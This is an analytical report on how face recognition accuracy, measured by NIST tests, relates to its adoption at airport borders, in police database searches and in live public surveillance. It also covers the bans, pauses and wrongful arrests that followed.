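Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated identity checks for departing flights using real border photographs. They built 567 galleries, each with entry photographs of 420 people, and searched them with 132,931 exit photographs from 2018 and early 2019. The people in each gallery came from the same region of the world, because passengers on one flight often do. The team tested 29 algorithms and set the cut-off so that only one in 3,333 searches for people not on the flight would return a match.

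With one stored picture per passenger, the best algorithm recognized 99.87 percent of travellers at the first attempt, including everyone on 428 of the 567 flights. With an average of six pictures each, it recognized everyone on 545 flights. The team also tried galleries of 42,000 people, about as many as might pass through an airport security line. Error rates were often three times as high, but the best algorithm still missed only 0.43 percent of travellers.

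In 2007 Congress specified that the government should verify 97 percent of travellers' exits, which gives this study an independent usability threshold that most of the history lacks. With one stored picture, two algorithms from June 2018 missed 8.1 and 18.9 percent of travellers, so neither would have met the requirement. Three from late October 2018, two by NEC and one by Microsoft, missed between 0.7 and 1.3 percent. The best software had therefore crossed the threshold by then, and may have done so earlier, since Grother and colleagues ran only a selection of the older algorithms.

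However, they did not publish these results until July 2021, so anyone who wanted to forecast the crossing had to use the visa scores instead. A false positive rate of one in 3,333 across 420 people is equivalent to a false match rate of about one in 1.4 million per comparison, close to the strictest setting in the table above. At that setting, the best FNMR was 3.3 percent in August 2017, which narrowly missed the requirement, and 2.5 percent in February 2018, which narrowly met it. A forecast based on the visa scores would therefore have placed the crossing at most eight months before the first algorithms known to have passed on real exit photographs. This is a good result for a proxy, but it was partly luck, because the exit photographs were worse and NEC, which supplied the matching software for US departures, does not appear in the February 2018 table.

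### When the systems arrived

Apple announced Face ID in September 2017 and began selling phones with it that November. Apple said a random stranger had a one in a million chance of unlocking a phone. NIST's scores did little to help predict this product. Its closest test compared selfies with portraits taken the same day, used fewer than 500 people and allowed a false match rate a hundred times higher than Apple's figure. Face ID also measures the shape of the face by projecting thousands of infrared dots onto it, rather than relying on an ordinary photograph. Apple had bought PrimeSense, a maker of depth sensors, in 2013, more than three years before NIST's continuous test began. Google had released a face unlock feature for Android in 2011, even though a printed photograph could fool it.

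CBP first tried face matching at departure in June 2016, on a flight from Atlanta. Grother and colleagues date the airline boarding pilot to late 2018. By May 2020 the system was running at 27 airports, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. CBP counted about 44 million travellers, including arrivals, by February 2020 and more than 500 million by the end of 2024. A rule that took effect on December 26, 2025 lets the government photograph nearly all foreign nationals whenever they enter or leave the country. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, expected to need three to five more years to cover every commercial airport and seaport.

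In 2019, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, began trying cameras that compare a traveller's face with the photograph on an identity document. In 2024, it had them at just over 80 of more than 400 airports.

The European Union's Entry/Exit System started on October 12, 2025. For visitors from outside the EU, it replaces passport stamps with a database record that includes a face image and, for most adults, fingerprints. Member states adopted the law in 2017 and at first expected to start in 2020. They had until April 10, 2026 to bring the system to every crossing point.

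### What set the pace

Congress called for an automated record of entries and exits in 1996 and for a biometric one in 2004, when the best published verification software still rejected one genuine pair in five at a lax setting. These mandates explain why CBP wanted such a system, but not why it arrived when it did. Funding fits the timing better, since Congress set aside up to $1 billion in visa fees for the system in December 2015, six months before the Atlanta trial.

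Accuracy probably did affect the choice of method. DHS tried fingerprints at two airports in 2009, and they were accurate enough, but collecting them at a gate took staff and time. A camera could work while passengers walked past, and the government already held photographs of most of them. Once software could match those photographs reliably, face recognition avoided the collection problem, which better fingerprint matching could not have solved.

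After that, cameras and boarding procedures limited performance more than algorithms did. The share of travellers a gate verifies is roughly the share photographed multiplied by the share matched. With NEC's October 2018 software, which matched 98.7 percent, an airline would have had to photograph 98.3 percent of passengers to reach 97 percent overall. With the best 2021 software, it would still have had to photograph 97.1 percent. DHS's inspector general found in 2018 that CBP's pilot had confirmed 85 percent of passengers. GAO reported in 2020 that the system met its matching targets but missed its target for taking pictures because airlines did not photograph everyone.

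When NIST staff watched boarding at five airports in June 2019, some cameras took no photo, or took one only after the passenger had stepped away and come back, and airline staff sent people to the manual check. One camera photographed an employee near the gate and matched that person to a passenger. The simulation leaves out travellers whom the cameras never photographed, so its miss rates are too low as a forecast of the whole process. It also leaves out second attempts, which would reduce misses. Patrick Grother told NIST that the study did not address cameras, which he described as an influential variable.

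In a 2022 DHS test, four camera systems photographed 575 volunteers walking through in small groups, and ten algorithms tried to identify them. DHS attributed about 97 percent of the errors to the cameras and 3 percent to the algorithms, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. For groups of two, 17 of the 40 camera-algorithm combinations identified more than 95 percent of users. Those 17 included nine of the ten algorithms but only two of the four cameras. Moving groups are harder to photograph than one person at a border desk, so cameras would probably cause a smaller share of the errors there.

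Procurement slowed deployment further. By July 2021 the best algorithm made about a tenth as many errors on exit photographs as NEC's 2018 software, and Grother and colleagues urged agencies to write upgrades into their contracts. TSA's administrator told Congress in 2024 that, at current funding, the agency would not finish installing its identity-checking machines until the 2040s. In Europe the delays came mostly from the central database and from countries whose border posts were not ready. Even after the launch, ACI Europe, the airports' trade association, reported waits of up to three hours in December 2025. It blamed the waits largely on the time needed to register first-time visitors, so better matching would have done little to shorten them.

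### Audits, opt-outs and bills

Official criticism has mostly been about consent and oversight. GAO found in 2020 that CBP's privacy notices were sometimes out of date or missing, and that the agency had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners. In December 2019 CBP dropped a plan to require face photographs of US citizens, days after it became public. Citizens can still decline to be photographed and show a passport instead.

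TSA also lets travellers refuse face checks, but several senators have complained that signs are unclear and that officers discourage refusal. Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced a bill in November 2023 to stop the programme unless Congress authorized it. A milder version in 2025 would have strengthened the right to refuse. The Senate Commerce Committee scheduled a vote on it that July but withdrew it after airlines and travel groups objected. A bipartisan group of senators also asked DHS's inspector general, who agreed in early 2025, to examine the programme. At the start of 2026, federal policy was moving towards more face checks, with the new photography rule in force and no statute limiting TSA's cameras.

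None of these steps followed a change in NIST's scores. The debate over TSA's cameras grew as more passengers encountered them, and by then the software had already been accurate for years.

### Estimating the lead time

For US departures, the visa scores crossed the 97 percent requirement in February 2018. The airline pilot began late that year, and the system had reached 27 airports by May 2020, which gives a lead time of between nine months and a little over two years. This estimate is weak because it relies on a proxy and because CBP had started its trials in 2016, before any of the scores existed. NIST published scores on photographs from the job itself after the rollout was well under way, so the lead time on that measure is negative.

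Measured from the same threshold crossing, the lag for the other government systems was about six years to TSA's 80 airports and nearly eight to the start of the European system. A different threshold would change these figures a good deal. Australia opened automated passport gates in 2007 and Britain began trying them in 2008, when the best published scores were still those of the 2006 test. For a gate with an officer nearby, software may have been good enough a decade before it met the American requirement.

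In 2018 it was reasonable to conclude from NIST's reports that accuracy would no longer hold back face checks on cooperative travellers. An agency's legal deadlines, budget and cameras were better guides to when it would introduce the checks.

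## Police searches of photograph databases, and the bans and pauses that followed

American police were searching photograph databases by face more than a decade before the software's errors fell steeply between 2013 and 2018. They could start early because a detective only wants suggestions and can discard most of them. Campaigners and lawmakers reacted much later, mostly while the software was improving, and usually in response to a product or a scandal.

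### Searches before the fall in errors

The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, set up its face recognition search system in about 2001. A year later, the best verification software in the government's test still rejected one in five pairs of photographs of the same person at a lax setting. Maryland launched a system in 2011, and the FBI was running searches by December of that year. The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University documented this history in *The Perpetual Line-Up*, an October 2016 study based on more than 100 requests for police records.

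By then about 117 million American adults, or 48 percent, had a photograph in a database that police could search by face. Many had never been arrested but were included because at least 26 states allowed searches of driving licence photographs. The Pinellas County system ran about 8,000 searches a month for 242 agencies. The FBI ran 118,490 searches of its own database in four years, less than a third of the Pinellas rate.

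Few agencies seem to have based their software purchases on test scores. The Center found only two that had made a purchase conditional on accuracy: the San Francisco police and an emergency service near Seattle. One vendor, FaceFirst, advertised 95 percent accuracy, but in its contract with a San Diego agency it disclaimed liability for falling short of that figure.

The early software was of some use to police. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition leads in the first five years of their programme, which began in 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). Arrests are not convictions, but this many of them suggests that detectives' threshold for usability was low, and that the software had passed it before the large gains in accuracy.

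The Center asked legislatures to restrict these searches rather than ban them, by requiring reasonable suspicion before a search and usually a court order for searches of licence photographs. No state had a comprehensive law at the time. The Center also wanted NIST to test for racial bias, since a 2012 study with an FBI co-author had found lower accuracy on Black people, women and young adults. A Maryland legislator offered a bill based on the study, according to Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016).

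### Clearview AI

Clearview AI's service is the clearest example of a police use that began after neural networks had replaced earlier face recognition methods. Its founders met in 2016 and began selling it to police in 2017, according to DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020). The company copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other websites, so officers could search for people whose pictures no government held. Few people outside policing knew about it until the *New York Times* published an investigation in January 2020. The company said more than 600 agencies had started using it in the previous year, according to the *Times*, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition* (2020).

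Pictures on social media show faces at odd angles and in bad light, which older software handled poorly, so the new networks probably made Clearview's product practical. This was hard to foresee from published scores, because Clearview did not appear in NIST's results until late 2021, and DW reported an accuracy figure of about 75 percent without a false positive rate.

The product's gallery was also larger than any NIST had tested. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of three billion photographs returns about 3,000 false matches, though some of these will be multiple photographs of the same wrong person.

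NIST published the large improvement in November 2018, and most of the 600 agencies joined in 2019, so the lead time was about a year at most. A reader of the mugshot scores could have predicted that police would buy better software, but not that a company would assemble such a gallery.

### Gender Shades and San Francisco's ban

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs did best on lighter-skinned people and on men, and the gap in error rates reached 34 percentage points, according to the summary in *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021).

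The audit tested gender classifiers, not face recognition. A gender classifier assigns one photograph to a category, while a recognition system scores the similarity of two photographs. Errors in gender classification do not establish a false match rate for recognition, but it was reasonable to find them suspicious, because a company that trained one product mostly on light-skinned faces might have trained others the same way.

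Companies responded to public audits by improving the task that auditors published scores for. Amazon and Microsoft both updated their gender classifiers after such audits, and *Saving Face* (2020) found that their gaps between groups were smallest on that task. When their software guessed people's ages, the gap between the groups it did best and worst on was still about 29 percentage points.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was selling to police. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, a disproportionate number of whom were people of color. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default cut-off of 80 percent, although Amazon's documentation recommended 99 percent for police work. The ACLU replied that a product with an unsafe default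 and little guidance was itself dangerous.

Those percentages are similarity scores and don't directly measure accuracy. The ACLU searched for 535 members of Congress in a gallery of 25,000 mugshots, and about 5 percent of the searches returned a false match. That implies a false match rate of roughly one in half a million per comparison. The default threshold of 80 percent was stricter than it sounds, but searching even a modest gallery involved enough comparisons to produce some false matches.

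San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in May 2019, the first such ban by an American city. The ordinance cited civil liberties and racial injustice. The vote came six months after NIST announced that the best software was 20 times better than in 2013, and seven months before NIST published its main results on race. The city passed the ban even though its police were one of the two agencies known to have asked for accuracy tests when buying the software.

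### NIST's demographic report

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured demographic differences in face recognition. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, portraits from immigration applications, visa photographs and pictures from border crossings. Only the mugshots came with the person's race, so for the others the team used country of birth as a rough proxy and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

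They kept each algorithm's cut-off the same for everyone, as nearly all real systems do. Many academic studies instead adjust the cut-off until each group has the same false positive rate, then compare misses. This hides differences in false positives, which turned out to be a much bigger problem than differences in misses.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between groups | 10 to more than 100 times | Usually less than 3 times |
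| Application portraits | Highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia; lowest for Eastern Europeans | Too rare for gaps to be measured well |
| US mugshots | Highest for American Indians; raised for Black and Asian people | Higher for Asian people and American Indians; lowest for Black people |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |

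A hundredfold gap means that a system with a false match rate of one in 10,000 for one group has a rate of one in 100 for another. The results for false negatives, or missed matches, depended more on picture quality. On the lower-quality border photographs, miss rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, but on well-lit mugshots Black people had the lowest miss rate.

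Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests training data matters, though Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes. Some search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC, had no detectable gap in false positives.

Both sides could therefore find support in the report. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, concluded in January 2020 that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist, and the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, cited ITIF's paper, while campaigners quoted the hundredfold gaps. People's risk of these errors depended on which algorithm their police had bought, and Grother and colleagues advised owners to find out how their algorithm performed.

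The false positive results also apply less directly to detectives than to most other users. An investigative search has no minimum similarity score, so it returns, say, 50 candidates whatever the suspect's race, and the outcome depends on the person who reviews them. The contents of the database can still disadvantage one group, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for every group. The Center on Privacy & Technology pointed out in 2016 that high arrest rates probably put a disproportionate number of Black people in mugshot databases, where a search can wrongly suggest them.

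Grother and colleagues reported that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic gap is tolerable in any biometric application. Lawmakers therefore had no agreed threshold for judging the results. The size of the gap is still in dispute. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best verification algorithm in March 2025 had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Small samples and mislabelled photographs may exaggerate such ratios. Klare, whose company sells the software, told the Federation that it finds racial gaps of only about 1.5 times in practice.

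### Company pauses and partial reversals

On June 8, 2020, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, which it later extended indefinitely. On June 11, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until Congress regulated it. All three decisions came during nationwide protests, within 17 days of a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd. NIST had published its demographic report six months earlier. The first publicly known wrongful arrest based on a face recognition match, of Robert Williams in Detroit, did not become news until June 24.

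The pauses had a limited effect on police searches because NEC, Idemia and Clearview, which supplied many of them, kept selling.

After years of denials, the New Orleans police department confirmed that it had used face recognition. A month later, in December 2020, the city banned police use of the technology. In July 2022, after violent crime rose, the city council let police request searches when investigating violent offences. In 2021, after a newspaper revealed that detectives in Norfolk had used Clearview, Virginia passed a law that stopped local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval. A second law allowed it again from July 2022, with conditions.

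One of Virginia's conditions is unusually relevant to forecasting because it is a minimum score on a NIST test. The software must reach at least 98 percent true positives on at least one relevant NIST dataset, with "minimal" variation between demographic groups. The law does not fix a false positive rate or the length of the candidate list. On NIST's rebuilt mugshot test, the best 2013 software had the right person in the top 20 in 97.1 percent of searches, just short of the requirement. The best 2018 software did so in 99.85 percent, at least four years before Virginia's lawmakers set the threshold. On a harder measure, automatic search of 12 million people at a strict cut-off, even the two leading systems in March 2021 missed 3 to 5 percent, so they would have failed if the law had required that kind of search.

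### Whether better accuracy answers the objections

Rob Jenkins, a psychologist at the University of York, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons in 2022 that he used to say the trouble with face recognition systems was that they didn't work, but now more often said the trouble was "that they do work" (transcript on openparliament.ca). He attributed the change to about five years of impressive progress. He also warned that the remaining errors could be surprising and that the technology would keep changing during any moratorium.

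People who object to face recognition's errors should oppose it less as its scores improve, while people who object to being tracked should oppose it more. Both objections were already in the Center's 2016 study, so anyone forecasting the political reaction in a given city would have had to guess which one would prevail.

ITIF argues for regulated use. Its August 2019 statement, *ACLU Claims About Facial Recognition Are Misleading*, gives vice president Daniel Castro's response to a second ACLU test, this time on California legislators. Castro said federal tests had consistently found the technology highly accurate, and better than people at identifying faces. The ACLU had again used an 80 percent cut-off and had not shared its data, so nobody could repeat the test.

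ITIF had argued the year before that a ban would undercut public safety. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and American investigators have used it to find victims of sex trafficking, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A ban would end such identifications, whereas rules on when police may search and what they must do before an arrest could prevent many of the errors.

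Gerchick and Cagle of the ACLU argue that test scores cannot establish that police use is safe. NIST counts a search as successful if the right person is anywhere on the list, but a detective who gets hundreds of candidates may pick the wrong one. No laboratory has the local police database or the full range of poor-quality photos that officers submit. An overall score can also hide large differences between groups. One NEC algorithm had a true positive rate above 98 percent in some tests, but its false positive rate was more than three times as high for Black men as for white men.

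Critics also object that even error-free face recognition would let a government follow people to a protest or a doctor's office. The ACLU therefore supports a federal moratorium on its use by police and immigration agencies.

ITIF's argument about accuracy is strong for good photographs. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that leading 2023 algorithms found the right entry in 99.9 percent of searches of 12 million mugshots, and failed only because of serious facial injuries or long-term ageing. It adds that accuracy "falls off sharply" without a cooperative subject and standard photography. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the algorithm that did best on mugshots missed about one match in 500 on them, but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk pictures with visa photographs. Stills from security cameras are often worse than kiosk pictures.

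The ACLU's point about candidate lists is also sound, but it supports rules on police procedure at least as well as it supports a ban. Accuracy tests can't settle the group's objection to tracking, which is a judgment about government power.

### The wrongful arrests

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, a 2026 ACLU article by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after false matches. In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15. The table covers 12 of these 14 people and one other case, from Kentucky, and gives the main publicly known failures.

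| Person and place | Arrest | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | February 2019 | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit | July 2019 | Police overlooked his tattooed arms, which the suspect did not have |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | January 2020 | The store-camera picture was poor |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, on Maryland warrants | June 2021 | Someone on a mailing list ran the search; detectives compared the photographs by eye and did not check where she had been |
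| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis | August 2021 | The picture was grainy and showed a hooded, partly hidden face; police had no solid corroboration |
| Alonzo Sawyer, Maryland | March 2022 | Police relied on a probation officer who had met him only briefly |
| Randal Quran Reid, Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant | November 2022 | Police apparently did not check whether he had been in Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | February 2023 | She was eight months pregnant and the suspect was not |
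| Jason Killinger, Reno | September 2023 | Police relied on a match from a private security system |
| Robert Dillon, Florida | August 2024 | The picture was poor, the lineup misleading, and police withheld contrary evidence from the court |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky | 2024 | A detective allegedly relied on the match alone |
| Trevis Williams, New York | April 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
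| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, on a North Dakota warrant | July 2025 | Police apparently did not check whether she had been in North Dakota |

The list also includes Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in Phoenix and Beau Burgess in Orlando. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail, and Kimberlee Williams and Lipps each spent about six months there.

The software suggested an innocent person in every case, which can happen even when the algorithm works properly. If the real culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate on the list is innocent. The algorithm has failed in the sense that NIST measures only if the culprit is in the gallery and the software ranks a stranger higher. The public accounts rarely establish which of these happened. A more accurate algorithm would help only if the culprit was in the gallery.

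Poor photographs contributed to at least three of the arrests. In WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026), Nathan Wessler of the ACLU described the picture in Dillon's case as a low-resolution still, taken at an angle, with the face in shadow. Most of the people wrongly arrested after false matches have been Black, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, but Dillon is white. Even an algorithm that is equally accurate across demographic groups can suggest the wrong person from such a poor picture.

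Police procedure failed in nearly all the cases. Lineups were a particular weakness. Officers showed witnesses the software's candidate beside people who looked less like the suspect, and Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to this practice. A witness's choice normally counts as independent evidence, but the software had already searched a large database for someone who resembled the culprit, so the witness may only have confirmed the resemblance. Dillon's case had other warnings. A restaurant employee had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and a licence plate search found no trace of his car nearby, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

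An error rate can't be calculated from these cases, because the number of searches nationwide is unknown. The Federation of American Scientists counted only nine cases in March 2026, and either count may be incomplete because defendants may never learn that police ran a search. The Pinellas public defender said in 2016 that the sheriff's office had never disclosed a search to the defence.

### US law and federal use in 2026

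Yu and Wessler count more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that ban police from using face recognition. Other places regulate what happens after a search. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup, and Indiana has passed a similar law. All three Detroit arrests on the ACLU's list came before the settlement, but this is weak evidence that the rule works, since wrongful arrests can take years to become public.

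Departments' own policies have been less reliable. Osorio's complaint says that the police in Florence, Kentucky, already treated matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead and ruled that police may not arrest someone solely on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage. Killinger has sued in Reno, and police training is a central issue in that case, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026). Lipps is seeking $10 million from Fargo and a detective.

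Congress has not passed a general law on police face recognition. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a September bill that would require explicit congressional authorization for federal biometric systems.

Meanwhile, federal agencies have expanded their use of face recognition. By July 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using border face recognition technology on American streets, according to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025). Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, explains that an officer points a phone at someone and an app called Mobile Fortify returns personal details and any deportation order. The app has made mistakes, and officers have used it on US citizens. ICE also plans to give local police, potentially at more than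 1,000 agencies, a second app that would search hundreds of millions of images.

This street use began about seven years after software passed the 97 percent requirement for airport exits. The border scores are a poor guide to accuracy on the street, because officers there search a far larger gallery than the few hundred expected passengers searched at a departure gate.

### What lawmakers and companies responded to

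The table shows how long each major response came after a likely trigger and after NIST's November 2018 report, which made the large fall in search errors public.

| Response | Likely trigger | Delay after trigger | Delay after NIST's 2018 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban, May 2019 | ACLU test of Amazon's product, July 2018 | 10 months | 6 months |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft decisions, June 2020 | Killing of George Floyd, May 2020 | About 2 weeks | 19 months |
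| New Orleans's ban, December 2020 | Police admission, November 2020 | 1 month | 25 months |
| Virginia's restrictions take effect, July 2021 | Clearview's exposure, January 2020 | 18 months | 32 months |
| New Orleans and Virginia allow regulated use, July 2022 | Concern about crime, at least in New Orleans | Unclear | 44 months |
| Detroit's warrant rule, June 2024 | Arrest of Robert Williams, January 2020 | 53 months | 67 months |

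Products and scandals explain these decisions better than test scores do. No ban followed a worsening in NIST's figures. Test results did provide arguments, and *Gender Shades* was especially influential even though it tested a different technology. Virginia's 2022 law is the clearest case of lawmakers using a score, and they used it to permit the technology. The triggers for these decisions are uncertain, because anyone looking back can usually find a recent event to explain a vote.

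The responses came between six months and more than five years after the 2018 report, a range too wide to predict when the next one will come. The lead time for the first wave of police use is negative, because Pinellas County had already been running searches for 17 years when NIST published the report.

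## Live facial recognition in public places

Live facial recognition compares the faces passing a camera with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts police to any match within seconds. It is probably the hardest common use of the technology. People keep moving, look away and block one another from the camera, and almost nobody in the crowd is on the list. Police in the United States and Britain tried it before it worked well. The early American projects ended, but British police continued until the software improved.

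### American trials from 2001 to 2003

In January 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, used face recognition software to scan around 100,000 people at the Super Bowl. The software flagged 19, and police arrested none of them. That summer the city connected face recognition software to street cameras in Ybor City, a nightlife district, but it dropped the system in August 2003 after two years without an arrest. Two companies' systems were tested at Boston's Logan airport for three months in 2002, using volunteers who posed as suspects at security checkpoints. The systems detected the volunteers 153 times and missed them 96 times, a miss rate of 39 percent, and the airport adopted neither.

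The US government's test scores would have been enough to predict these failures, but they were published too late. The 2002 vendor test, published in March 2003, included a watchlist task. With 3,000 people on the list, the best system identified 56 percent of them while raising false alarms on 1 percent of everyone else. In a crowd of 30,000, that would mean about 300 false alarms. Those results came from posed photographs. On pictures taken outdoors, the best software matched only about half of the pairs that showed the same person, even at a false match rate of 1 percent.

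### The London trials and the Bridges judgment

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of NEC's software between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six and published a review in July 2019. They could verify only eight of 42 matches as correct. *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) still cites this result against the technology.

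Raji and Fried repeat a news report that 81 percent of the people flagged were wrongly identified. That figure counts as errors all 34 matches that were not confirmed as correct, but identity checks showed only 14 of them to be wrong. Officers dismissed another 16 as implausible without stopping anyone, and lost the other four people in the crowd. The share of wrong matches was therefore between 33 and 81 percent, and probably near the top of that range, since officers had reasons to doubt the 16 they dismissed.

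South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took the force to court over it. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use unlawful. The force had no clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist or where it could place cameras, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a later case. The appeal judges also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. They did not ban the technology, so a force with tighter rules and better evidence could keep using it.

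### The National Physical Laboratory's test

According to the Metropolitan Police, the two forces knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well, but they wanted to know how it performed on the street. They asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test it. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the test.

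In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers walked repeatedly past the cameras at five real police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most were film and television extras, and some were police cadets. About 132,000 members of the public passed the same cameras. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk, so the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) knew who had passed and when.

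NPL later ran the saved video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs, about 20 times larger than any the police had used. It first left out the volunteers' photographs, so that any alert on a volunteer was false, and then added them to count misses. Each rate comes from about 4,000 walks. The large watchlist produced enough errors to study, and Mansfield divided the false positive rates by 17.8 to estimate the rates for a more realistic list of 10,000. The last column applies those estimates to a busy day.

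| Score cut-off | Miss rate (FNIR) | FPIR, 178,000 photographs | Estimated FPIR, 10,000 photographs | False alerts per 30,000 passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 6% | 1.15% | 0.065% | About 20 |
| 0.58 | 12% | 0.48% | 0.027% | About 8 |
| 0.60 | 15% | 0.25% | 0.014% | About 4 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 11% | 0.30% | 0.017% | About 5 |
| 0.62 | 18% | 0.05% | Below 0.004% | About 1 or fewer |
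| 0.64 | 21% | 0% | Below 0.004% | About 1 or fewer |

In the earlier London trials, the software missed about 28 percent of people on the watchlist and had an FPIR of about 0.1 percent. At that rate, it would produce 30 false alerts in the same crowd, even though those watchlists held only 2,000 to 4,000 photographs. False alerts per photograph on the watchlist had since become roughly 15 to 30 times rarer.

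Although 4,000 walks produced no false alerts at 0.64, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 4,000, which scales to about 0.004 percent on the smaller list. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because the walks came from only 405 people and a few individuals caused most of the false alerts at other settings.

The miss rates would probably be higher in police work, because the volunteers' watchlist photographs were new and of good quality, and NPL had told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Crowding clearly raised the miss rate. On the busiest day the system missed 17 percent of volunteers at a cut-off of 0.60, and 23 percent of those shorter than 170 centimetres, probably because taller people blocked the view.

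Racial differences depended on the cut-off. Black volunteers made 29 percent of the walks but were 22 of the 33 volunteers who set off false alerts at 0.56. At 0.60, with the looser detection settings, seven volunteers set off false alerts, none of them white. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at that setting, but seven people are too few to rule one out. He recommended a cut-off of 0.60 or higher and told MPs he believed police did not use the lower ones, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

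### Why most alerts can be wrong when errors are rare

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. Its announcement, Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), reports ten false alerts and 962 arrests. The system raised 2,077 alerts in total, according to Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. These figures give two error rates:

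- **Per face scanned:** 10 ÷ 3,000,000, or about 0.0003 percent.
- **Per alert:** 10 ÷ 2,077, or about 0.5 percent.

A live facial recognition system can wrongly flag a very small share of the faces it scans even when most of its alerts are false. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The system wrongly flagged 0.081 percent of the faces, but 87.5 percent of its alerts were false.

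As in the earlier street-camera example, so few passers-by are on the watchlist that even rare errors can outnumber correct alerts. If F is the number of false alerts per face and T the number of correct ones, then

share of alerts that are wrong = F ÷ (F + T).

In the Metropolitan Police's figures, the software raised about one correct alert for every 1,500 faces, or 0.07 percent. If it had also raised false alerts on 0.07 percent of faces, half of its alerts would have been wrong, even though more than 99.9 percent of passers-by would not have triggered a false alert.

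Results depend heavily on the crowd and the watchlist, as a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations shows. By June 2026 the police had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate per face was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but either hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past or the system missed those who did. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that by September the trial had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without leading directly to an arrest.

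London's live facial recognition has improved a lot since 2020, but it is hard to measure by how much. The South West Londoner, a local news site, reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. The 2020 figure matches the rate from a single deployment at Oxford Circus, which produced only eight alerts.

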